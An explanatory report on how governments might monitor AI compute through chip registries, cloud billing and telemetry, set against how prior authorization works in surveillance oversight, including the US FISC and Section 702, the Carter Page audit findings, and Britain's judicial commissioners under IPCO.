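# Prior Authorization and After-the-Fact Review in Compute Monitoring

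## What is compute monitoring, and where could an independent check come in?

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. In compute monitoring, a government collects or uses information about who owns, rents or uses large amounts of compute and where it is located. Officials want this information partly to enforce export controls, which limit who abroad may obtain advanced chips, and partly to find out who is building the most capable AI systems.

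In the neighbouring field of surveillance, several democracies have independent bodies that oversee the officials who gather information. Some decide beforehand whether to approve surveillance. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approves foreign-intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret and after hearing only the government. In Britain, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve certain surveillance warrants before they take effect. Other bodies carry out reviews afterwards. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes, and Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) reviews how national security laws work. The right model for compute monitoring depends on what officials can learn from compute records and what they do with them.

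### Chips, data centres and rented computing power

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at once, and AI models consist mostly of such calculations. The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU). A server holds several chips, many linked servers form a cluster, and a data centre is the building that houses the clusters and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips. Developers use these data centres mainly for training, in which a model learns from a large dataset over weeks or months, and for inference, in which the finished model answers its users.

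Many developers rent computing power because building a data centre costs so much. Their engineers log in over the internet, run their own software on the provider's machines and pay for the time. This is called "infrastructure as a service", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains as remote access to servers, storage and networking. The customer never receives a chip. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, therefore used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts.

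Chips are easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which are easily copied. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out that nobody can run tens of thousands of chips inconspicuously, that governments can give physical goods to some people and withhold them from others, and that anyone can count them.

### What a cloud provider can see

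The example from here on is an invented company, Merrow, which designs antibiotics with AI. It owns 500 chips in a hall in its home town and rents 6,000 more from a cloud provider for 120 days to train a new model. The table lists the information the provider would hold about Merrow. It is based on the work of Heim and colleagues, who drew on interviews with commercial providers and on published privacy policies.

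| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider hold it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, internet addresses, times of access | Yes | Often |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Electricity use, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
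| Server readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents | Code, training data, model settings | Normally no | Does not arise |

A provider can estimate how much computation a customer has used from the billing data it already has. Providers charge by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), and Merrow's invoices show 6,000 chips running 24 hours a day for 120 days, or about 17.3 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and Merrow uses 40 per cent of that capacity on average. The total is then roughly 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That matters because the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting line at 10²⁶.

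This figure is only an upper limit for any one model, since Merrow could have used the same hours on ten small ones. The technical readings narrow it down. Traffic between servers shows which are working on the same job. Training tends to keep chips busy at a steady rate with little external traffic, while a model that serves users needs a constant internet connection.

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told these apart with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but mostly on workloads that researchers had run themselves. They warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, using only the power draw of a single chip. Coarser readings reveal less, and *Hardware-Level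 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation or financial modelling.

A rival would pay for this information, even though collecting it doesn't require anyone to read Merrow's code or data. The hours show the scale of the new model, and a fall in training followed by a rise in internet traffic suggests that a launch is close. Compute data therefore mostly puts commercial secrets and research plans at risk. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield warn that each additional party with access raises the chance of a leak, and that central control over such a valuable resource gives officials more opportunities for corruption. Merrow would need protection beyond privacy law, which offers companies limited help. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects individuals, and that such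 laws typically put fewer constraints on data about companies, which makes things simpler for regulators.

Compute monitoring collects personal data mainly through know-your-customer checks, which require a seller or cloud provider to establish who its customers are and who controls them. Banks have done this for decades. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that compute providers run these checks on anyone who rents enough compute to train a leading model. The provider would track each customer's chip-hours and run the check before the customer crossed the threshold. It would collect the company's proof of incorporation and list of directors, along with the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers of the people who ultimately own or control it. It would report customers who fitted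 a "high-risk" profile to the government. Egan and Heim argued that the scheme needed no access to code or data, but conceded that providers would find it hard to verify what customers said the compute was for. They also expected some customers to split their work to stay below the threshold, as bank customers had split transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold.

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule on foreign customers that adopted part of the idea. It had not finalized the rule by March 2025, when an archive of AI laws collected the text. By then, critics had called such duties incompatible with privacy rules, an objection recorded in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). The objection has more force against the Commerce proposal, which covered every foreign customer of a US provider, than against the 2023 scheme,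 which covered a handful of very large customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a narrower know-your-customer duty in the November 2026 BIS rule on remote access to chips.

### Four decisions, one company

Suppose Merrow's government starts monitoring compute by creating a chip registry, a government record of who owns advanced AI chips and where the chips are. Merrow must register its 500 chips and report any sale, even though nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. Every other owner has the same duty. Parts of such a system already exist in private hands. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in November 2026 that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies which chips they hold and where, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export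 controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Congress, meanwhile, was close to adopting a Chip Security Act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

A year later an official hears that Merrow may be letting a barred foreign company use some of its rented chips. She opens Merrow's registry entry, and then the cloud provider's file on its owners, payments and hourly usage. Her decision to open these records concerns one named company, which may never learn of it. Heim and colleagues would in many cases have the provider keep such records and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. They would reserve routine reporting to the state for cases such as very large training runs.

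The agency then changes the reporting rules to require telemetry, which is data that the chips or data centres send automatically, instead of a yearly chip count. The telemetry consists of weekly figures on location and use. The registry keeps its name and legal basis, but the state can now see when Merrow's training runs start and stop. This is a material change, meaning one that alters what officials learn about people or firms or how they may use that information.

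Finally, the agency takes enforcement action. Because the telemetry seems to confirm the tip, the agency fines Merrow and orders the cloud provider to cut it off, seventy days into its next training run. Providers can do this at once because they control the machines. Heim and colleagues also list milder steps, such as stopping only the suspicious workload or reducing the number of chips. If the telemetry was wrong, the agency can refund the fine, but it can't restore the weeks of computing Merrow lost while its chips went to another customer.

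### Before, during and after

An independent body could step in at any of these four points, either beforehand or afterward. Under prior authorization, officials must obtain a binding decision from an independent body before they use a power. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights distinguishes two versions in the second volume of *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017). Either the independent body issues the authorization itself, or a minister or official signs an order, which the body reviews before it takes effect. In after-the-fact review, an independent body examines a power that officials have already used, or a law that has already operated, and usually issues findings and recommendations.

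Arguments over prior authorization and after-the-fact review often confuse three questions: when the check happens, whether it binds, and how much it covers. The timing of a check doesn't determine whether it binds or how much it covers. The agency may ignore an expert panel's comments on the draft telemetry rule, but it must obey a court that later cancels Merrow's fine. A check may cover a single case, such as the official's request for Merrow's file, a whole programme, such as all openings of cloud records in a year, or the law behind both. The FISC, for example, approves some surveillance target by target, but under Section 702, which covers the collection of foreigners' communications, it approves yearly rules and leaves the choice of targets to the agencies.

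Wide coverage makes prior review harder. The Agency for Fundamental Rights observes that the strength of prior review of bulk surveillance depends on how detailed the warrant's description of purposes is. With a single target, the judge can see who will be watched and why, but an application to open cloud records "for export-control purposes" would give a judge almost nothing to test.

Continuing inspection comes between the early and late checks. An independent inspector examines how officials use a power while they are using it. In Merrow's country, the inspector would have standing access to the agency's logs and would review a sample each month to check whether officials had a proper reason for opening each file. Unlike the agency's own spot checks on companies, this inspection examines the agency itself. An inspector who finds a mistake in week three can raise it while the file is still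 open and before any penalty is imposed.

Many systems combine all three forms, and the early check can make the later ones easier. According to *Surveillance by intelligence services*, prior approval helps make later review meaningful, presumably because it leaves a written record of what officials asked for and why. In Belgium, according to the same report, the State Security service must send a written request with reasons to an Administrative Commission before it uses exceptional surveillance methods. The commission answers within four days, and a refusal is final for the service. If the commission agrees, it notifies a separate oversight body, the Standing Committee I, which can overrule it.

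Proposals for compute monitoring have leaned towards lighter forms of oversight. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield suggest public comment on draft rules, whistleblower protection, inspectors general inside the regulator, judicial review, advisory boards and public reports. None of these requires officials to get an independent body's consent before they act. They also defend intervening in advance against AI developers where a harm would be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. The same reasoning could apply to the regulator, so that the less a mistaken order can be undone, the stronger the case for checking it first.

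### Necessity and proportionality

Whoever does the checking needs a standard, and the usual one in surveillance law has two parts. The first is necessity, which means that officials need the information or measure for a purpose the law allows, and that nothing less intrusive would do. Even a necessary measure must also be proportionate, which means that the gain is worth the harm to the people or firms affected.

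In Merrow's case, the official who suspects forbidden sharing probably needs the list of accounts that used the rented chips and their hours for the months in question. Three years of usage readings for every project would fail the necessity test, because they add nothing to the suspicion. If the official instead suspected that a registry form was late, the full usage record might be necessary as the only way to prove when the chips arrived, but exposing a company's research schedule over a small paperwork fine would be disproportionate.

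Applying the standard takes technical knowledge as well as legal training. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, wrote in 2007 that the value of judicial control depends on the judges' expertise in assessing security risks and balancing them against rights. A judge reviewing requests for compute records would also have to know what the records reveal. A judge who thought power readings were harmless routine data would approve requests for them too easily.

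## How does the US surveillance court approve surveillance in advance?

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978 after a Senate committee found that officials had spied on Americans for years because of their political views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The Chief Justice selects eleven federal judges to serve on the court for up to seven years while they continue to hear their ordinary cases. They approve surveillance of individual targets and, under Section 702, the rules that agencies must follow for a year at a time.

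### An application for one target

Suppose the FBI suspects an engineer in Ohio of passing secrets to a foreign intelligence service. An agent gathers the facts, and Justice Department lawyers turn them into an application. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) lists its main contents. The application must identify or describe the target, and the applicant must swear to the facts indicating that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power. It must also state what information the FBI wants and how long it wants to listen, and propose "minimization procedures", rules that limit what agencies collect, keep and share about Americans.

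Before the application reaches a judge, the agent must also follow the Woods procedures, FBI rules from 2001 that require a file with a supporting document for every factual claim. A senior national security official, often the FBI director, must then certify that the FBI is seeking foreign intelligence and couldn't reasonably get it by ordinary investigation. The Attorney General must approve the full application.

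The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's (2026) annual letter to Congress. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, described the review of this draft in a 2013 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The court's staff lawyers read the draft, question the Justice Department's lawyers about it and write an analysis for the judge on duty. The judge may ask for more facts, propose conditions or call a hearing. The government can still revise or withdraw a weak draft at this stage.

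The judge then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and uses the phone or account that the FBI wants to monitor. Probable cause means a fair probability on the facts presented, which is well short of proof. Only the government takes part. If it loses, it can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, but the engineer can't appeal an approval because he doesn't know about the case.

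An order against an American lasts at most 90 days, while one against a foreigner can last up to a year. To extend the surveillance, the government must file a new application and the judge must find probable cause again. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance without waiting for a court order if an application follows within seven days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government can also go without a court order for up to a year when it monitors channels that only foreign powers use and is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

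### Yearly rules under Section 702

Section 702 covers foreigners outside the United States whose messages pass through American companies. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a "certification" to the court with three sets of procedures attached. Targeting procedures govern how agencies pick foreigners and avoid picking Americans. Minimization procedures govern what agencies keep and share, and querying procedures govern how officials search the collected messages.

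The judge checks whether the procedures comply with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. If they don't comply, the judge can order the government to fix them. If they do, the judge approves the certification for up to a year, and the government can direct phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of the people it selects. A company can challenge a directive before the FISC, which can hold the company in contempt if it ignores an order to comply.

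The certifications cover broad subjects. Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* lists counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking. The court issued three Section 702 orders in 2025, one of them for a new certification on drugs, according to *ODNI Transparency Report Reveals Increased FISA Activity in 2025* (Collins, 2026). Agencies targeted an estimated 349,823 people or groups under the certifications that year, according to a figure from the intelligence director's office cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). By comparison, individual orders for electronic surveillance covered between 500 and 999 people.

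Congress chose yearly approval because of the number of targets. In January 2007, a FISC order let the government decide which foreign communications had a probable link to Al Qaeda. When the government asked for a renewal in May, the court resumed making that decision itself and required an application for each target. The Bush administration complained that this work consumed "considerable resources" and had opened an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a temporary law that August and Section 702 the following year.

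To get an individual order, the official would have to tell a judge why she wanted Merrow's cloud records and for which months. Under the yearly model, a judge might approve a rule that lets officials open the records of any customer whom a credible tip links to a barred foreign company. The agency would decide whether the tip about Merrow was credible, and the judge might never see Merrow's name. The judge could still reject the rule as too loose, as the FISC did in 2011 with part of the government's internet collection.

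### Approval figures

Two official bodies count the FISC's decisions on individual surveillance and get very different results. The Justice Department counts only final applications. It filed 254 in 2025, and 250 of those sought electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and changed the proposed order in eight, or about 3 per cent.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also includes drafts in its counts. It records a modification if a judge's reading of a draft led to a substantive change in the proposed order, and a denial if the government gave up after learning that the judge would refuse. The table gives the office's figures for electronic surveillance and physical searches. The 2024 column adds up three categories that the office lists separately and includes one application still pending at the end of the year.

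| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications received | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Granted with a modified order | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

By this count, the judges changed or refused 39 per cent of applications in 2025, up from about a quarter in 2024. The two counts differ just as widely for business records applications, the type closest to a request for a cloud provider's files. The government filed three of these in 2025. The Justice Department reported that the court had modified none of the final orders, but the Administrative Office reported that the court had modified all three.

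Even the second count is a poor measure of how strict the court is. A modification may be as small as a new reporting duty or a shorter period of surveillance. But the Administrative Office does not count cases in which the government added facts in response to the court's questions but did not change the proposed order.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether the judges review applications carefully, because the government chooses what to submit. If a demanding court rejects every weak application, the department's lawyers soon learn to stop sending them, and the court ends up approving nearly everything, as a careless court would. A high rate also doesn't prove that the applications were good, since a judge can approve a persuasive application whose facts are wrong. Someone has to compare the application with the evidence behind it to find those errors.

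### The Carter Page applications

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, made that comparison in a December 2019 report. Carter Page had advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy, and the FBI suspected him of working with Russia. The FISC approved surveillance of him in October 2016 and renewed it three times in 2017. Horowitz found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and seventeen in total by the last renewal application.

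The FBI's applications omitted several facts that counted in Page's favour. Page had for years been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, but the FBI did not mention this. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that conflicted with those reports, and the FBI did not disclose the conflict in its renewal applications. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to deny Page's relationship with the other agency, and he later pleaded guilty.

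Horowitz found no evidence in documents or testimony that political bias had caused the FBI to open the investigation, but he was not satisfied with the agents' explanations for the errors. The Justice Department later conceded that two of the four orders were invalid, as The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* notes.

The judges and their staff could have asked harder questions, but they had no way to find a document the FBI had left out. In an ordinary trial, an opposing lawyer would look for it. A judge deciding whether to open Merrow's cloud records would have the same problem if the official didn't mention that her informant worked for a competitor.

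Horowitz then examined whether the Page case was unusual. In March 2020 he reported on a sample of 29 applications to monitor Americans, which eight FBI field offices had prepared between 2014 and 2019. The FBI could not find the Woods file for four of them. His staff compared the other 25 with their files and found apparent errors or poorly supported claims in every one. The applications averaged about 20 problems each, and the worst had about 65.

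Many of the 20 problems per application were missing documents or small discrepancies, so counting them all as falsehoods would overstate the danger. Horowitz had also not yet judged whether any would have mattered to the court. In a fuller audit in September 2021, he reported that the department had told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. He also reported that at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications approved from January 2015 to March 2020 had a missing or incomplete Woods file. Horowitz had picked the 29 applications by judgement, not at random, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for all applications. But they show that the FBI often broke its own accuracy rule without the court noticing.

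Critics of judicial warrants cite the Page case as proof that a judge's approval is worthless. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article in favour of warrants, argues that the case supports them, since the inspector general could count the errors only because agents had sworn to written applications. That is a good argument for requiring a written application, but it depends on someone auditing the file later. The FBI surveilled Page for nearly a year, and Horowitz reported his findings more than two years after the surveillance ended.

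### Friends of the court, accuracy rules and audits

In 2015, after leaks revealed that the FISC had secretly approved the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, Congress tried to address the lack of anyone opposing the government in the court. It told the court to appoint a "friend of the court" (*amicus curiae*) in cases that raise a new or significant question of law, unless the court finds the appointment inappropriate. This is an outside lawyer with security clearance who advises the judges and can argue against the government. Since 2024 the court must also appoint one for every yearly Section 702 review, unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. The court must normally rule within 60 days of an appointment.

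In 2024 the court appointed a friend of the court seven times, drawing on five people, and never ruled out an appointment as inappropriate. Their arguments can change the outcome. The 2024 law required the government to enable checks of foreign travellers against Section 702 data. A friend of the court warned that these checks could expose Americans' identities, and the court then limited what the National Security Agency could pass on, according to *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's summary of a PCLOB staff report. The blogger thinks the limits may go too far, because an American's name could matter when a traveller has ties to a drug smuggler.

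Friends of the court are less helpful with the kind of error Horowitz found. The court has to appoint one only when an application raises a difficult question of law, and an application that misstates the facts may not raise one. Friends of the court also can't appeal. Bills have proposed letting them ask a higher court for review, but the Congressional Research Service doubts this would be constitutional, because a person normally must have suffered an injury to appeal, and a friend of the court has not.

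Accuracy rules and audits address the facts more directly. After the Page report, the court ordered the FBI to explain how it would prevent similar errors, and appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, to assess the response. Kris called the FBI's plans insufficient and recommended more checks. The department has since expanded its own reviews to look for omitted facts as well as unsupported ones. A review that checked only whether each statement was supported would miss contrary evidence that an agent had left out. The 2024 law required sworn statements and restricted the use of press reports and material from political organisations. It also required transcripts of the court's hearings and allowed certain leaders of Congress to attend them.

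These reforms make it more likely that someone will catch an error, but the target still cannot take part in the proceedings. In an individual case, the judge still relies mainly on the government to disclose facts that weaken its own application.

### The ruling of 17 March 2026

The 2026 Section 702 review shows how the court handles a fault in a whole programme. On 17 March, the FISC approved another year of collection but objected to how officials searched the collected data. The ruling is secret, so the public knows about it only through senators and press reports, which IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* collects.

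The objection concerned filters that let an analyst viewing a foreign target's messages display only those exchanged with a particular American. If an FBI analyst had searched for that person by name, the law would have required internal approval, a written reason and a record. With the filter, the analyst could reach the same messages without any of these. The court reportedly held that filtering the results this way was itself a search for the American, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters.

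How much the ruling changed is unclear. According to the PCLOB staff report that The Volokh Conspiracy summarises, the Justice Department had already concluded that one FBI filter produced separate searches, and the FBI now records them. Without the text of the ruling, outsiders can't tell whether the court was criticising that filter, others like it, or the way the agencies had corrected it.

The ruling also casts doubt on the government's compliance figures. Eight days later, an official fact sheet said the FBI had followed the rules in 98.9 per cent of its searches for Americans. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article by critics of the programme, says officials had not logged the filtered searches as searches, so both the count and the audits left them out. If that is right, an auditor could have checked every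 logged search and still missed the filtered ones.

The court could have withheld its approval until the agencies had corrected the filters, but that would have put all Section 702 surveillance at risk because of a fault in one search tool. By the government's account, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. Conditional approval is much easier than refusal when a judge reviews a whole programme once a year, whereas refusing a single application only prevents the surveillance of one target.

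The government had until 13 September, 180 days after the ruling, to declassify it or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. It missed the deadline, Baratta (2026) reported later that month in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded the ruling's release in October, and the privacy group EPIC sued for it on 24 November. The ruling was still unpublished on 4 December. Some members of Congress have read it in a secure room, but they can't discuss its contents in the public debate over renewing the law.

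The Justice Department has appealed the ruling, according to the New York Times, but no outcome is public. Because the government is the only party, it can appeal to have the court's limits lifted, but people who think those limits are too weak cannot appeal.

### How collection outlived the law

Congress had extended Section 702 several times before the House of Representatives rejected another short extension on 11 June 2026, by 218 votes to 198. The law lapsed the next day. Collection continued under a transition clause in the 2008 act, which lets any order or directive in force when the law ends run until its own expiry date. The March approval expires on 17 March 2027. The FISC can still supervise the collection and compel companies to cooperate. In 2008 it ruled that it could enforce directives under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

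Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal because he feared that companies would start refusing to comply. Critics can fairly object that the clause weakened Congress's control, because the court's yearly approval kept the programme running for nine months after Congress had let its legal basis expire. Defenders of the clause can answer that Congress wrote it, and that an abrupt stop would cut off surveillance that a judge had lawfully approved.

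Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 4 December. The House had voted in April to extend it to 2029, but the Senate refused in June to take up the bill. In November supporters were trying to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, while civil liberties groups wanted a separate debate on whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual FISC order for each target from March 2027. The court handled 257 applications for such orders in 2025, and Section 702 had roughly 1,360 times that many targets.

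## How do British judicial commissioners check a minister's decision?

In Britain a minister decides whether surveillance may go ahead and a judge then reviews that decision, whereas at the FISC the decision is a judge's to make. Ministers used to decide alone, as the trade article *Regulator to take tough line on UK snooping activities* recounts, until Parliament added the judge in the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The arrangement is known as the double lock, and the judges, called judicial commissioners, belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). All warrants for investigatory powers have needed a commissioner's approval since December 2018, according to IPCO's *Safeguards governing investigatory powers now in effect* (2018).

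### From application to warrant

Suppose MI5, the domestic security service, suspects a freight agent in Hull of smuggling AI chips for a foreign intelligence service and wants to listen to his calls. An MI5 officer writes an application that identifies the man, sets out the evidence and explains why the interception is necessary and proportionate. The officer must also explain why a less intrusive method wouldn't work, and say who else MI5 is likely to overhear and whether that includes a lawyer or a journalist.

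Home Office officials check the application and pass it to the Home Secretary, who must decide personally. The Act allows interception only for national security, for serious crime, or for the country's economic well-being where that also affects national security.

The papers then go to a judicial commissioner, who reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. Neither the freight agent nor a lawyer representing him takes part. The commissioner can ask MI5 questions and consult IPCO's lawyers, inspectors and Technology Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts. If she approves the warrant, it takes effect for six months, and MI5 must go through both stages again to renew it.

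If the judicial commissioner refuses, she must give the Home Secretary written reasons. MI5 can then drop the request or write a narrower one, or the Home Secretary can ask the head of the office, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide. The Act provides no further appeal if he refuses too.

In an emergency, the Home Secretary can issue a warrant before a commissioner has seen it. A commissioner must then decide within three working days whether to approve it. If the commissioner refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. In 2024, 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 warrants for hacking into devices, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). This means the hacking could begin before a commissioner's review in almost a fifth of the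 hacking cases.

### The judicial-review test

The Act tells commissioners to apply the same principles as a court does in judicial review, the procedure in which judges decide whether a public authority has acted lawfully. English courts use two tests. Under the older one, from a 1947 case about cinema licences in Wednesbury, a decision is unlawful only if it was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it, and few decisions fail. Since the Human Rights Act 1998, courts have applied a stricter test when a decision interferes with a right such as privacy. The judge decides independently whether the interference is proportionate, even if the minister reasonably believes it is.

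The choice between the tests matters most when a request is defensible but too broad. Suppose a British minister signed a warrant for three years of Merrow's cloud records to investigate a suspicion about a single month. A reasonable minister might want the longer record for context, so a commissioner who used the Wednesbury test would approve the warrant. A commissioner who decided proportionality afresh could refuse it, because one month of records would be enough to investigate the suspicion.

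When the government published its draft law in 2015, critics feared that commissioners would apply the weaker test. David Davis, a Conservative MP, objected that the judge would check whether the minister had followed the correct procedure but not check the evidence. David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had recommended earlier that year that judicial commissioners issue most warrants themselves. Parliament kept the minister's role but required commissioners to examine necessity and proportionality carefully enough to meet the Act's general duties on privacy.

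The commissioners settled their position in March 2018. In Advisory Notice 1/2018, IPCO (2018) stated that they would not simply ask whether the minister's view was reasonable in the Wednesbury sense, because that would not give the public an independent safeguard. IPCO first issued the notice internally, after long discussions with the commissioners, and then published it for openness. Computer Weekly reported that the notice gave commissioners more scope to challenge a minister on necessity and proportionality than many commentators had expected.

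The notice answers much of Davis's objection, but it is only guidance, and a later Commissioner could withdraw it. Even judges who decide proportionality for themselves still defer to ministers on some points. In 2014 the Supreme Court considered the Home Secretary's refusal to let an Iranian dissident, Maryam Rajavi, come to speak in Parliament. The majority accepted that the court had to decide whether the ban was proportionate, but upheld it because they gave great weight to the government's prediction that Iran would retaliate against British people and interests.

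A commissioner who follows that approach will usually accept MI5's view of how dangerous the freight agent is, but she has much less reason to defer on whether MI5 also needs his wife's phone. The commissioners seem to concentrate on scope. Some warrants cover a group, such as a criminal gang, whose members the agency can't yet name. In its report for 2018, IPCO described a rigorous review of these applications, in which commissioners ask whether the warrant has clear limits and whether they can foresee whom it will affect.

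Defenders of ministerial control have the opposite worry, that an unelected judge might take over a decision for which a minister answers to Parliament. The limits on a commissioner's power weaken this objection. A commissioner can block a warrant but can't issue one that the minister has rejected, so a minister remains answerable for all surveillance that goes ahead.

### Approvals and refusals in 2024

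In 2024 the commissioners refused 13 requests out of about 7,200. The table groups the figures that IPCO gives for each power. When the police want to use equipment interference, which means hacking into phones, computers or networks, a chief officer makes the first decision instead of a minister.

| Type of request | Considered | Approved | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 3,058 | 1 |
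| Targeted equipment interference | 3,036 | 3,028 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as a bug in a home | 515 | 515 | 0 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 141 | 3 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 159 | 158 | 1 |
| Other bulk warrants | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Other requests | 222 | 222 | 0 |

Commissioners also asked for more information in 93 cases. In most of these, the agency supplied the information or revised its application, and the commissioner then approved it. Queries and refusals together make up about 1.5 per cent of the requests in the table. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* (2025) notes that commissioners refused few applications in 2023, as in previous years.

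FISC judges changed or refused 39 per cent of applications in 2025, but they aren't necessarily stricter than British commissioners. The FISC figure includes small changes to draft orders, while the British one covers only outright refusals and formal queries. British commissioners also see only applications that a minister or a chief officer has already approved. Brian Leveson, the current Commissioner, reports that applications consistently show a good understanding of the law, though a commissioner who approved too easily might have the same impression.

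The commissioners' workload gives more cause for concern. To save money, IPCO cut their number from 15 to 13 in October 2024 and the time each works from 90 days a year to 80. That leaves 1,040 working days a year between them, so at the 2024 workload each commissioner would have to make about seven decisions per day worked, even with no time spent on other duties. Renewals of familiar warrants may take little time, but a long application in a new investigation needs far more, especially if only the judge is checking it for weaknesses. IPCO maintains that the cut has not reduced its service.

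IPCO also authorises most requests for communications data, such as call records, but its staff decide these instead of judges.

### One office for approval and inspection

The Act also makes the Commissioner responsible for checking how agencies have used their powers. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 157 of police and other law enforcement agencies and 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Inspectors can look at logs, storage systems and finished operations, none of which exist when a commissioner reads an application.

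An application to intercept the freight agent's calls, for example, wouldn't show whether the agency could keep track of the recordings. IPCO's report for 2025 disclosed that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could not account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and other storage devices (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). Some may hold data obtained under the Act. IPCO did not allege that any had reached an adversary, and GCHQ conceded that its tracking system had not been good enough. Finding the fault did not get it fixed quickly. According to Martin, the underlying problems had come up several years earlier, and GCHQ still could not say how many devices it had lost or where they were.

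Inspection findings can affect which warrants commissioners approve. In 2019 MI5 admitted to IPCO that it might have broken the rules on storing and deleting intercepted material. After an inspection, Adrian Fulford, then the Commissioner, concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully and that its briefings to commissioners had not matched what it knew. His office also approved MI5's warrants, so he could take the finding into account when reviewing its next applications.

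IPCO routinely uses inspections to inform decisions about undercover police officers. A commissioner must approve any deployment that lasts longer than a year, and before each renewal, inspectors examine the operation and report on it. The commissioner therefore has independent evidence of how the police have used the power so far, which a FISC judge lacks when the FBI asks to extend surveillance. Commissioners approved all 102 of these renewals in 2024. Members of the Technology Advisory Panel also join some inspections, including those of MI5 and GCHQ, partly to give commissioners better advice.

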